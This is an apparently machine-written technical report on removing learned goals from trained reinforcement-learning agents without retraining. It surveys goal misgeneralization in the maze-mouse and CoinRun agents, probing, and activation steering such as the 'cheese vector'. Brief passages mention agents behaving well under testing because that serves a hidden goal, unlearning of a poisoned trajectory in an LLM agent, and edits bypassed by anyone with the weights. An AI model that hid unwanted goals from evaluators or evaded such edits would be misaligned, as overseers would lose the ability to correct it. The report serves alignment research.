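# Suppressing learned goals in trained agents at deployment without retraining

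## What a learned goal is and what suppressing it means

Suppressing a learned goal means changing a trained agent so that it stops pursuing one particular outcome but still does its other work. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this in deployed agents without retraining them. Suppression is needed because reinforcement learning, the usual way of training such agents, determines what an agent is rewarded for but not what it will pursue once its surroundings change.

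### A mouse, a maze and a reward

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the function that chooses an action based on each observation. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network's weights are numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one observation to the next. Its activations are numbers it computes from the weights and the current observation, so they change at every step. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores what happens, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Training produces weights that scored well, but the reward function itself never becomes part of the network.

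In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a family of networks to steer a cartoon mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It has 3.5 million weights, takes a 64 × 64 colour image of the maze as input, and can move the mouse in four directions or keep it still. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. Training took 200 million steps over 100,000 generated mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

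Then Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to it. In others, with the same weights, it passed the turning to the cheese and continued towards the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time: from the fork to the cheese along the path, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the cheese to the corner. The choice therefore depends on the layout. In a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same team wrote that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the corner", and that in some mazes it heads for neither.

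### How the corner became a goal

The mouse was never rewarded for going to the corner itself, but during training this nearly always brought it close to the cheese, so it earned almost the same score as going to the cheese. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues also found it in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and is rewarded for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. In another maze game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests and trained it with chests twice as common as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent routinely collected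 all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worth nothing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when few training levels penalize doing so. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and training finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy is close enough to the best that training may stop there.

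This proves that the bad outcome is possible, but not that training will produce it. Experiments give mixed results on how many counterexamples an agent needs. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In the maze, they widened the region where the cheese could be, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. For example, the mouse trained on the 5 × 5 region still relied on location, even though its training included mazes where the cheese was a few squares from the corner.

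Goals acquired this way can also outlast the training that produced them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent even though training had not constrained them. Preferences for the first object's features persisted after the second stage, even where the second object lacked those features. These are toy agents, and the second stage did not penalise the old goal, but the result is evidence against assuming that training on a new goal will overwrite the old one.

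### Telling whether an outcome is a goal

In this report, a goal is an outcome that an agent's behaviour reliably brings about and adapts to reach when circumstances change. Often ending up in the same place is only weak evidence of a goal, since a ball also ends up at the bottom of a hill. An agent can have a goal in this sense whether or not it has experiences.

Langosco and colleagues made the idea precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One treats it as the work of a policy optimising some reward function $R$, the other as the work of an arbitrary policy with no such aim. With prior weights $\eta$ over the candidates,

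$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new environment, $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average and the intended reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify what counts as low. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must be able to reach the intended goal in the new environment. This condition matters when planning an edit, because removing the corner goal helps only if the mouse can still find the cheese.

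*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a more practical test. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow; if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother. So an agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For an artificial agent, an observer can check this from outside. Let $\Gamma$ map each version of the environment to the policy that the agent follows there, and let $M'$ be a copy of the original environment $M$ in which the outcome is fixed in advance. If $\Gamma(M')\neq\Gamma(M)$, the agent adapted, and the outcome was among its reasons. A further condition keeps the set of fixed outcomes as small as possible, so that side effects are not counted as intended.

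Ward and colleagues applied this to two CoinRun agents from the earlier experiments. The default agent had trained with the coin always at the end of the level. It still runs to the end when the coin is directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. The other agent had trained with coins in many places. When the coin is directly in front of it, it takes the coin instead of running to the end, so it did intend to get the coin. The two agents would be hard to tell apart on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the far right.

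The test has limits. Checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible, so the CoinRun result strictly shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Under the definition, anything that adapts also counts as having intent. The definition is guaranteed to match an account based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences only if the agent responds optimally to every change, which no trained network does. The intervention can also change more than the observer intended. For example, GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the added sentence more likely made the content recognisable or shifted the model from helpfulness to caution.

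### The problem stated formally

Let $\pi$ be the trained policy, $g$ the target goal (the one to remove) and $T_1,\dots,T_k$ the retained tasks, which the agent should do as well afterwards as before. Write $P_g(\pi)$ for the share of rollouts, or complete runs, in which the agent pursues $g$, and $S_i(\pi)$ for its success rate on $T_i$. An edit $E$ turns $\pi$ into $\pi_E$. The problem is to find an $E$ that makes

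$$P_g(\pi_E)\ \text{low, subject to}\quad \frac{S_i(\pi_E)}{S_i(\pi)}\ \ge\ 1-\delta\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\delta$ is the loss one is willing to accept, and to apply it without gradient steps, the small weight adjustments of which training consists. The ratio is the edit's retention on task $i$. An edit that changes the target goal and nothing else has perfect locality.

The ban on gradient steps applies only while the goal is being removed, and several methods depend on earlier training. The target can also be a goal the designers wanted, such as cheese-seeking in the best-known maze experiment.

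A low $P_g$ can mean that the agent is indifferent to the goal object or that it avoids it. An indifferent mouse would walk over the cheese when it lies on the route and past it when it does not, while an avoidant mouse would take detours around it. Avoidance is itself a goal, and Ward's test detects it because moving the cheese still changes the route. The target for $P_g$ should therefore be the rate at which an indifferent agent would reach the object by accident, rather than zero. Langosco and colleagues computed this baseline for CoinRun, where an agent blind to the coin would still bump into it now and then. An agent far below the baseline is probably avoiding the object. Mini and colleagues reported that their edited mouse often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, which is indifference, though in a few mazes its behavior did not match.

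An edit can also stop an agent from reaching a goal by damaging its abilities. For example, a mouse that can no longer get round walls will not reach the cheese. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes failures of capability, where a policy acts incompetently in new conditions, from failures of goal, where it acts competently towards the wrong end. If an agent plans with one component that predicts what will happen and another that scores the results, an engineer could change the scoring and leave the predictions alone. The maze network has no such division, so the engineer has to use the retained tasks to tell a suppressed goal from a lost ability. This works only if those tasks draw on the same abilities as the target goal.

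Suppression makes the agent pursue or achieve the goal less often, while erasure removes the stored ability or information so that nobody can quickly bring it back. Editing activations suppresses a goal without erasing it, because the weights don't change and the original behavior returns when the edit is no longer applied. An operator can therefore undo a mistaken edit, but the edit offers no protection against someone who has a copy of the weights and can run the agent without it. Distinguishing suppression from erasure requires separate tests, such as trying to retrain the goal.

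### Retraining, and prevention during training

The established alternative is unlearning by further training. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, deal with an owner who withdraws permission to use an environment on which an agent trained. They fine-tune the agent so that its expected return $Q$ falls in that environment and stays put elsewhere, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_u=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)\rVert_\infty\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\not\sim S_u}\big[\lVert Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_{\pi}(s)\rVert_\infty\big],$$

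where $S_u$ holds the states of the withdrawn environment and $\pi'$ is the new policy. The two terms correspond to the two halves of the problem above. But Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as doing worse in it, so an agent that merely blunders about there has forgotten it. That suits their purpose, which is to stop outsiders from inferring the environment's layout from the agent's movements. It does not suit someone who wants a goal gone and the skill intact.

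Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, imagine a household agent that learned to put an alarm clock on a desk from a poisoned example that included a needless step, running the microwave. Forbidding the microwave altogether would spoil legitimate tasks, so they target the whole sequence of actions. During further reinforcement learning, they insert the unwanted sequence among the agent's real attempts and score it below the worst of them. They also object to methods that leave the weights unchanged, arguing that the agent keeps the capacity for the behaviour, which can resurface once someone bypasses the safeguard. This objection applies fully to activation edits, but it concerns their durability and does not show that they fail while in place.

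Designers can also try to keep the bad goal from forming. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it no longer earns reward. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralization within the range of levels the adversary can build. In their experiments, existing versions of the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The method needs a reliable reward signal in the rare levels the adversary chooses, and it can't help with an agent that is already deployed or with designers who change their minds after training.

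### Where an edit can act

Without retraining, there are five places to intervene:

- Activations: a small program adds to, subtracts from or overwrites some of the numbers during each pass through the network, and leaves the weights as they were.
- Features: a second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many, and the edit turns one of them down or off.
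- Weights: the operator subtracts a task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before training on one task. The edited network then runs with nothing attached.
- Explicit goal terms: some agents choose actions by consulting a formula or list in which each goal is a separate entry, and the operator deletes the entry.
- Detachable parts: the designer foresees the trouble, trains the unwanted goal into one marked-off part of the network and later removes that part.

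Goal terms and detachable parts are easy to target because the designer knows where the goal is. In the maze network, the goal's location isn't known in advance. The one layer that Mini and colleagues edited computes 32,768 activations for every observation, and somebody first has to work out which of them relate to cheese.

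## Finding a goal inside a trained network

Mini and colleagues first used the layout of a maze to predict which goal the mouse would pursue. They then looked for activations in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and changed them to see whether the mouse changed course. They believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy network.

### Predicting which goal the mouse will pursue

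Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 mazes. They discarded the mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner never part, and those with the cheese in its old training region, which left 5,239 runs. For each maze they took 11 measurements, mostly distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The final version has the form

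$$\Pr(\text{cheese})=\sigma\big(\beta_0-\beta_1 d_{\text{corner}}-\beta_2 d_{\text{path}}-\beta_3 d_{\text{line}}\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $d_{\text{corner}}$ and $d_{\text{line}}$ are the straight-line distances to the cheese from the corner and from the fork, and $d_{\text{path}}$ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. All three weights came out positive, so greater distances make the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The formula's 82.4% accuracy removes a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing "cheese", which is right in 71.4% of mazes.

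The measurements overlap heavily, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to another. Six of them beat the constant guess on their own, and all six together reached 84.1% accuracy. The team chose these three distances because they were the only three whose coefficients kept the same sign when the regression was refitted on 2,000 random splits of the data. Removing $d_{\text{corner}}$ lowers accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers it by less than a percentage point.

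The distance $d_{\text{line}}$ helps to predict the mouse's choice even when $d_{\text{path}}$ stays fixed. This is odd because mice can't walk through walls, so a mouse that planned the shortest route would have no use for $d_{\text{line}}$. Mini and colleagues took the result to mean that cheese nearby in the image activates the goal, although they were less sure of this effect than of the effect of path length.

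An engineer can use this kind of prediction to choose where to test an edit. At a fork where the two goals lie in different directions, suppressing one changes which way the mouse turns. In a maze where one corridor leads to both, the mouse would walk the same way before and after the edit.

Behaviour alone can still leave the goal ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved towards a goal square in a grid written out as text. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to how well it did, so it had no bias towards one corner like the mouse's. But it picked up a key that opened nothing in 17% of runs, and when two equally short routes led to the goal and one held a key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It might have acquired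 a goal of collecting keys or wrongly expected a door, and its route would be the same either way. The paper also gives two general reasons to look inside the network. An agent that fails to reach something may have it as a goal but be unable to reach it, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

### Activations that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They plotted these grids, moved the cheese and found by eye 11 channels that changed with the cheese's position. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activations sits where the cheese is and moves when the cheese moves.

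A channel might track the cheese without influencing the mouse. The researchers tested for influence by resampling. They ran the network on maze A, but replaced the values of the 11 channels with those the same network computes for maze B, then ran the remaining layers as usual. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the mouse act as if the cheese were where it is in maze B.

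Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The mouse often ignores distant cheese, so an unchanged action doesn't mean that the channels failed. When the replacement values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse mostly went to the top right, its usual destination.

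The 11% is a bigger problem, because it means the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position. A second experiment on 30 mazes shows the same thing. The team resampled the channels one maze at a time and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, using 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
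|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increases the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as it should, but about 70% of their effect is present even when the cheese stays in place. Mini and colleagues called this result somewhat weaker than expected. They suggested they might have picked channels with unusually strong influence on behaviour, and noted that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. Switching off these 11 channels to remove the goal would therefore probably disturb more than cheese-seeking.

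### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Next, the team chose a square in the maze and set a single activation, at the matching position in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze, and it worked in many others, though not for every square.

To measure the effect, they used the probability that the mouse walks straight to a square $s_t$, adjusted for the length of the route:

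$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

Here $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ are the moves along the only direct route, so $P_{\text{path}}$ is a typical probability of making the right move at each step. With the real cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average $P_{\text{path}}$ of 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. The relative difference grows with distance. On a ten-step route with those probabilities at every step, the mouse would make no wrong move about 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Squares far from the usual route between the bottom left and the top right were the hardest to steer the mouse to.

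Putting real cheese on the square, without editing the activations, worked better than either edit. Real cheese affects every part of the network that responds to cheese, whereas the edit affects only what depends on the 11 channels. Mini and colleagues therefore concluded that the network has more cheese-seeking circuits than they had found. The later layers receive only this layer's output, so any missing information about the cheese must be in the other 117 channels, in a form that nobody spotted by eye. Part of the difference could also arise because real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel, which one large number imitates only crudely.

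The gap matters more for removing a goal than for redirecting one. Editing one strong pathway is enough to send the mouse somewhere new, but the mouse can keep seeking cheese through any pathway the edit misses. Subtracting the "cheese vector" avoids the need to find every pathway because it edits all 128 channels at once.

### Reading a goal with a probe

Most representations don't look like a map, so researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations while the agent's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score

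$$l_k=w_k^{\top}g,$$

where $g$ is the vector of activations and $w_k$ a vector learned for that answer, and picks the answer with the highest score.

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to spread themselves over three landmarks. A probe on the first hidden layer of one agent's network predicted where the other agents would end up with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. The same probe was less accurate on the raw observations and no better than chance on the network's outputs.

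Such figures need to be compared with a baseline. With the standard training method, one of the agents went to the same landmark in 99% of successful runs, so a probe could score almost perfectly by always naming that landmark. Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the agents' order during training to remove these habits. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for the problem with a recovery score, $(\text{acc}-\text{maj})/(1-\text{maj})$, where $\text{acc}$ is the probe's accuracy and $\text{maj}$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. With three equally common landmarks, 50–70% accuracy gives a recovery score of 0.25 to 0.55.

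A probe can accurately read information that the agent does not use. The maze image contains the cheese, and early layers pass on much of the image, so a probe could probably locate the cheese even in an agent that never goes near it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments with control tasks, in which researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns those too, its accuracy on the real labels may reflect its own learning more than anything in the network.

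Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, their probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probe had only 160 weights, so it had little room to solve the puzzle itself, and it did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. They could also steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by changing its activations to represent that plan.

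An intervention like this settles whether the agent uses a representation, provided that it has a fair comparison. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot policies, removes the direction that a probe has found. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the edited activations are

$$h'=h-(\hat w^{\top}h)\,\hat w,$$

and if behaviour changes, the direction probably mattered. This is directional ablation. Any sufficiently large push can change behaviour, however, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with one of equal size in a random direction.

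A null result is harder to interpret, because an agent whose behavior doesn't change may store the same information elsewhere, as the maze network does, or in a form that no single direction captures. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B encodes a rough map of its grid, including the goal's location, but non-linearly, so a linear probe could miss much of it.

How accurately a goal can be read also depends on the layer. Matiisen and colleagues read the landmarks more accurately from the first hidden layer than from the second. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer sequence model trained on records of agents pursuing unlabelled subgoals. Probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards, but after long training, accuracy fell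 again near the output. Layers near the output seem to represent the next action more than the goal behind it, which makes them a poor place to look for a goal.

### Agents that store their goals differently

The mouse's network has channels for the maze's one reward object. In Heist, a related game, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks, and then take a gem. One network trained on Heist has five image-processing layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's network. It heads for the blue key first about 93% of the time even when there are no locks and it could take the gem immediately. In its first layer, five channels each identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, but in later layers the objects share channels. When experimenters put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same later-layer channels responded in almost the same pattern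 but at different levels.

Shifting those activation levels changes which key the agent takes first. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last image-processing layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. This seems to happen because the layer marks places the agent has yet to visit with strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects things, so a uniform increase resembles a later stage of the game. When the experimenters set the activations for one region to zero, the agent stayed away from that region whichever object was in it. To make this agent give up the green key, an engineer would therefore have to find the key in each level of the game and edit the activations for that region. Most of these results come from one network at one point in its training. The zeroing experiment is better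 evidence than the large shifts, because the shifts push activations outside their normal range and zeroing does not.

Researchers trained a much smaller agent in a 4 × 4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle, alternating every few rounds between rewarding the blue key and rewarding the purple one. The agent needed more than one of these phases to learn either task from scratch. Later, it regained a score of about 0.9 out of 1 within each phase, across ten random seeds. This hints that the network may have kept its navigation skills and changed only a small part that sets the target. But nobody has located that part, and every switch took further training, so the experiment doesn't show that the goal can be switched without training.

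An agent trained on CoinRun may have no coin representation to find. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on fixing the failure in that game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin. In one level, it jumps against the right-hand wall forever, even though the coin is visible behind it.

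In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied the same agent indirectly by training two helper policies on levels with the coin moved. At every step, a helper selected either the agent or an expert to act. The helper that received the screen as input called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

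That conclusion may be too strong. They never trained a probe to detect the coin, and they looked in a layer close to the output, where goals are hard to read in other agents too. In the Heist network, probes identify the current target with 99% accuracy in the third layer but perform at chance in the last. An earlier layer of the CoinRun agent might still represent the coin.

If they are right, an engineer could perhaps stop this agent running to the right but could not redirect it to the coin, because the network would have no representation of the coin to edit. An agent seems to represent an object only if doing so helps it during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent went for coins everywhere. The mouse was also trained with cheese in varying positions, within a 5 × 5 region. Two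 related networks whose training region was only one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the top-right corner area.

### Goals left over from earlier training

So far the target has been one goal in an agent with one training history. Many agents go through several stages of training, and Brown and Young, who found that early preferences survive a second stage, also worked out how the stages interact. Across more than 100 training sequences, they describe each object by a list of features $\phi$, its colour and shape, and give it the value $v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during training, while the matrix $S$, fitted once for all agents, records how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses them. Training on a goal $\phi_g$ pushes $w$ until that goal's value reaches a fixed level $1/\tau$. For any other object $\phi'$, it follows that

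$$\Delta v(\phi')=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}-v_0(\phi_g)\Big)\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2},$$

where $v_0(\phi_g)$ is the new goal's value before the stage begins. The fraction measures how similar the two objects are to the network. If the old goal has little in common with the new one, the fraction is close to zero and the old value stays where it was. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross, for example, still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

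The bracket explains why agents trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone. After the first stage, the agent already values red, so the value it places on a red cross starts close to the level that training requires. The second stage therefore changes little, and part of that change strengthens the value placed on red. The second stage also does not fully erase what the agent learned about the first goal's other features. Agents that had seen more different features in training went on to pursue more kinds of objects.

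The model was fitted to 298 agents, some trained with distracting objects in the maze, and correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs. A version that used only the last stage was correct in 77.3%. A version that used both stages but not their order was correct in 87.1%, so the order matters much less overall than the existence of an earlier stage.

An engineer therefore can't identify all of an agent's goals from its most recent reward function. If the newest goal is removed, an older one may then control the agent's behavior, as when a mouse that ignores cheese can still head for the corner. The goal may also have no clear boundary. If "get the red cross" is actually a preference for red plus a preference for crosses, suppressing the response to red leaves crosses attractive and may spoil a retained task that involves red objects. Offering the agent pairs of objects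 before and after an edit, as Brown and Young did after training, would reveal both problems.

Their evidence is entirely behavioural and comes from one type of network, with a single random seed per agent. The ten numbers in $w$ summarise the choices of networks with 4.8 million weights. Nobody has looked inside those networks for representations of red or crosses to see whether an edit could separate them.

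## Subtracting a goal from the network's activations

To subtract a goal from a whole layer, an engineer records the layer's activations once with the goal object in view and once without, then subtracts the difference from the layer's activations. Mini and colleagues tried this on the layer where they found the eleven cheese-tracking channels, and the mouse largely stopped going for the cheese.

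### The cheese vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the mouse on its starting square, run the network on an image of the maze with the cheese in it, and record the layer's activations.
2. Take the cheese out of the image, change nothing else, and record the activations again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is a steering vector $v$, which the team called the cheese vector.
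4. Let the mouse run. At every step, compute the layer's activations $h$ as usual, replace them with $h-v$, and pass the result to the remaining layers.

Write $h(x)$ for the activations when the mouse is on square $x$, $h_\varnothing(x)$ for the same without cheese, and $x_0$ for the starting square. Then

$$v=h(x_0)-h_\varnothing(x_0),\qquad h'(x)=h(x)-v=h_\varnothing(x)+\big[h(x)-h_\varnothing(x)-v\big].$$

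When the mouse is on the starting square, the bracketed term is zero, so the later layers compute exactly what they would in a maze without cheese. On any other square, the term is the difference between the cheese's contribution there and its contribution at the start. The edit works well only if the cheese's contribution hardly changes with the mouse's position, which training does not guarantee.

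In 100 mazes, the team measured the probability that the agent would step towards the cheese at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Subtracting $v$ cut the median from 0.81 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to the step towards the corner. The probability of stepping towards the cheese rose in only one maze, by 0.005, ignoring changes small enough to be noise. Scaling $v$ before the subtraction made no appreciable difference.

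As a control, the team added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of $v$, and the mouse's moves became incoherent. When they subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse could still navigate the maze, but it went to the corner. The team also tried the procedure on the other maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked in much the same way on every network whose mouse ever takes a detour to reach the cheese.

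These figures describe one move at a fork, not complete runs. They also provide little evidence about retention, because the mouse has no other task to test it on.

Adding the cheese vector $v$ had no effect on how often the mouse chose the cheese. If $v$ set the overall strength of cheese-seeking, as the team had first guessed, adding it should have made the mouse choose the cheese more often. The median probability was 0.81, so there was room for an increase.

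### The corner vector

Cheese was the goal the designers intended, so an engineer trying to repair this mouse would rather remove the corner. The team built a vector for that too. They had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more readily when it can get closer to the extreme corner. So they opened a path to that corner, ran the network on the altered maze and on the original with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the original's activations from the altered maze's. (The paper's main text prints this subtraction the other way round. The order given here is the one in its appendix, and it fits the results.)

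Adding the corner vector made the mouse more likely to turn towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so, and therefore did not correct the goal misgeneralization.

One possible explanation is that the vector represents an open path to the corner. Adding it would make the later layers respond as though such a path existed, but in a maze without one, subtraction would have nothing to remove. The method is also harder to apply to goals of this kind in general, because every maze has a top right, so nobody can record activations for a maze without one, as they can for a maze without cheese.

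The two vectors can also work together. In an example maze, Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector in the same run, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went all the way to the corner. They had expected that the edits might interfere with each other. They claim in the appendix only that the edits "sometimes" do not, and they show pictures of one maze but give no numbers for the 100 mazes.

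### A different vector for each place

The corner vector from one maze often works in others. The cheese vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of where it was in the first. One cheese vector made the mouse ignore cheese on the same square of a second maze with different walls, but had no effect in a third maze where the cheese was elsewhere.

The map-like channels may explain this, since each position in their grids covers about one and a half squares of the 25 × 25 game board. If the cheese moves by a square or two, its new patch of activations still overlaps the old one, so subtracting the old patch removes much of the new one. When the cheese moves further, the subtraction lowers activations where there is no cheese and leaves the patch at its new position unchanged.

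Averaging vectors would not help, because the average of two patches is two fainter patches rather than one patch halfway between them. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes the same problem more generally. Adding a scaled vector works when the concept lies along a straight line in the activations, and many concepts may not.

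An operator would therefore need a new vector whenever the cheese moved. If each vector works for two squares in every direction, it covers a 5 × 5 block, and 25 vectors might cover the whole board, though nobody has tried this. The operator would also have to know where the cheese is. An operator who can paint the cheese out of an image to compute $v$ could instead paint it out at every step and get the exact effect that $v$ approximates. Activation edits are more useful when the operator can't delete the goal's trigger from the input.

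### Perception or motivation

The main objection to calling this goal removal is that the edit may only stop the mouse from seeing the cheese, which would leave intact its tendency to approach any cheese it does see. Mini and colleagues lean towards this reading, and write in their appendix that the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a particular location.

The edited mouse often moves as if the cheese were hidden. This doesn't show whether it fails to see the cheese or sees it and is indifferent, because it would move the same way in either case.

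The failure to transfer is better evidence, because an edit that switched off a general tendency to seek cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The failed addition also fits. If the network already detects the cheese clearly, a stronger signal may have no effect, whereas a stronger motive should change its choices. Neither result is conclusive, because the network could have a separate tendency to seek cheese at each location, and each tendency could already be at its maximum.

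The team tried subtracting the vector at every available layer, and only the one they chose gave interesting results. If the edit only hid the cheese, it should also work in earlier layers, since at the input it would amount to painting the cheese out. The search was quick and did not include a measured comparison, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the chosen layer does more than pass on the image.

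The network may also have no motive separate from perception. On that view, a patch appears where the cheese is, and the "motive" is just the way later layers turn that patch into moves. By the behavioural definition used here, the goal is suppressed either way. The difference between removing a motive and blinding the agent shows up in situations the edit does not cover. A mouse that can't see cheese on one square will still go for cheese on another. An agent with several sources of information might learn about the object from one the edit does not touch and pursue it as before. A blinded agent will also fail at any retained task that requires knowing where the object is.

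That last consequence suggests an experiment. Researchers could train a network on two tasks, using the colour of the maze's border to indicate which one applies. The agent would earn a reward in the first task for reaching the cheese, and in the second for reaching the open square furthest from the cheese. They would then compute the cheese vector on the first task and subtract it during both. If the edit stops the agent from seeing the cheese, its performance on the second task should fall to the level of an agent from which the cheese is hidden. If the edit removes only the pursuit of cheese, the agent should still perform well on the second task.

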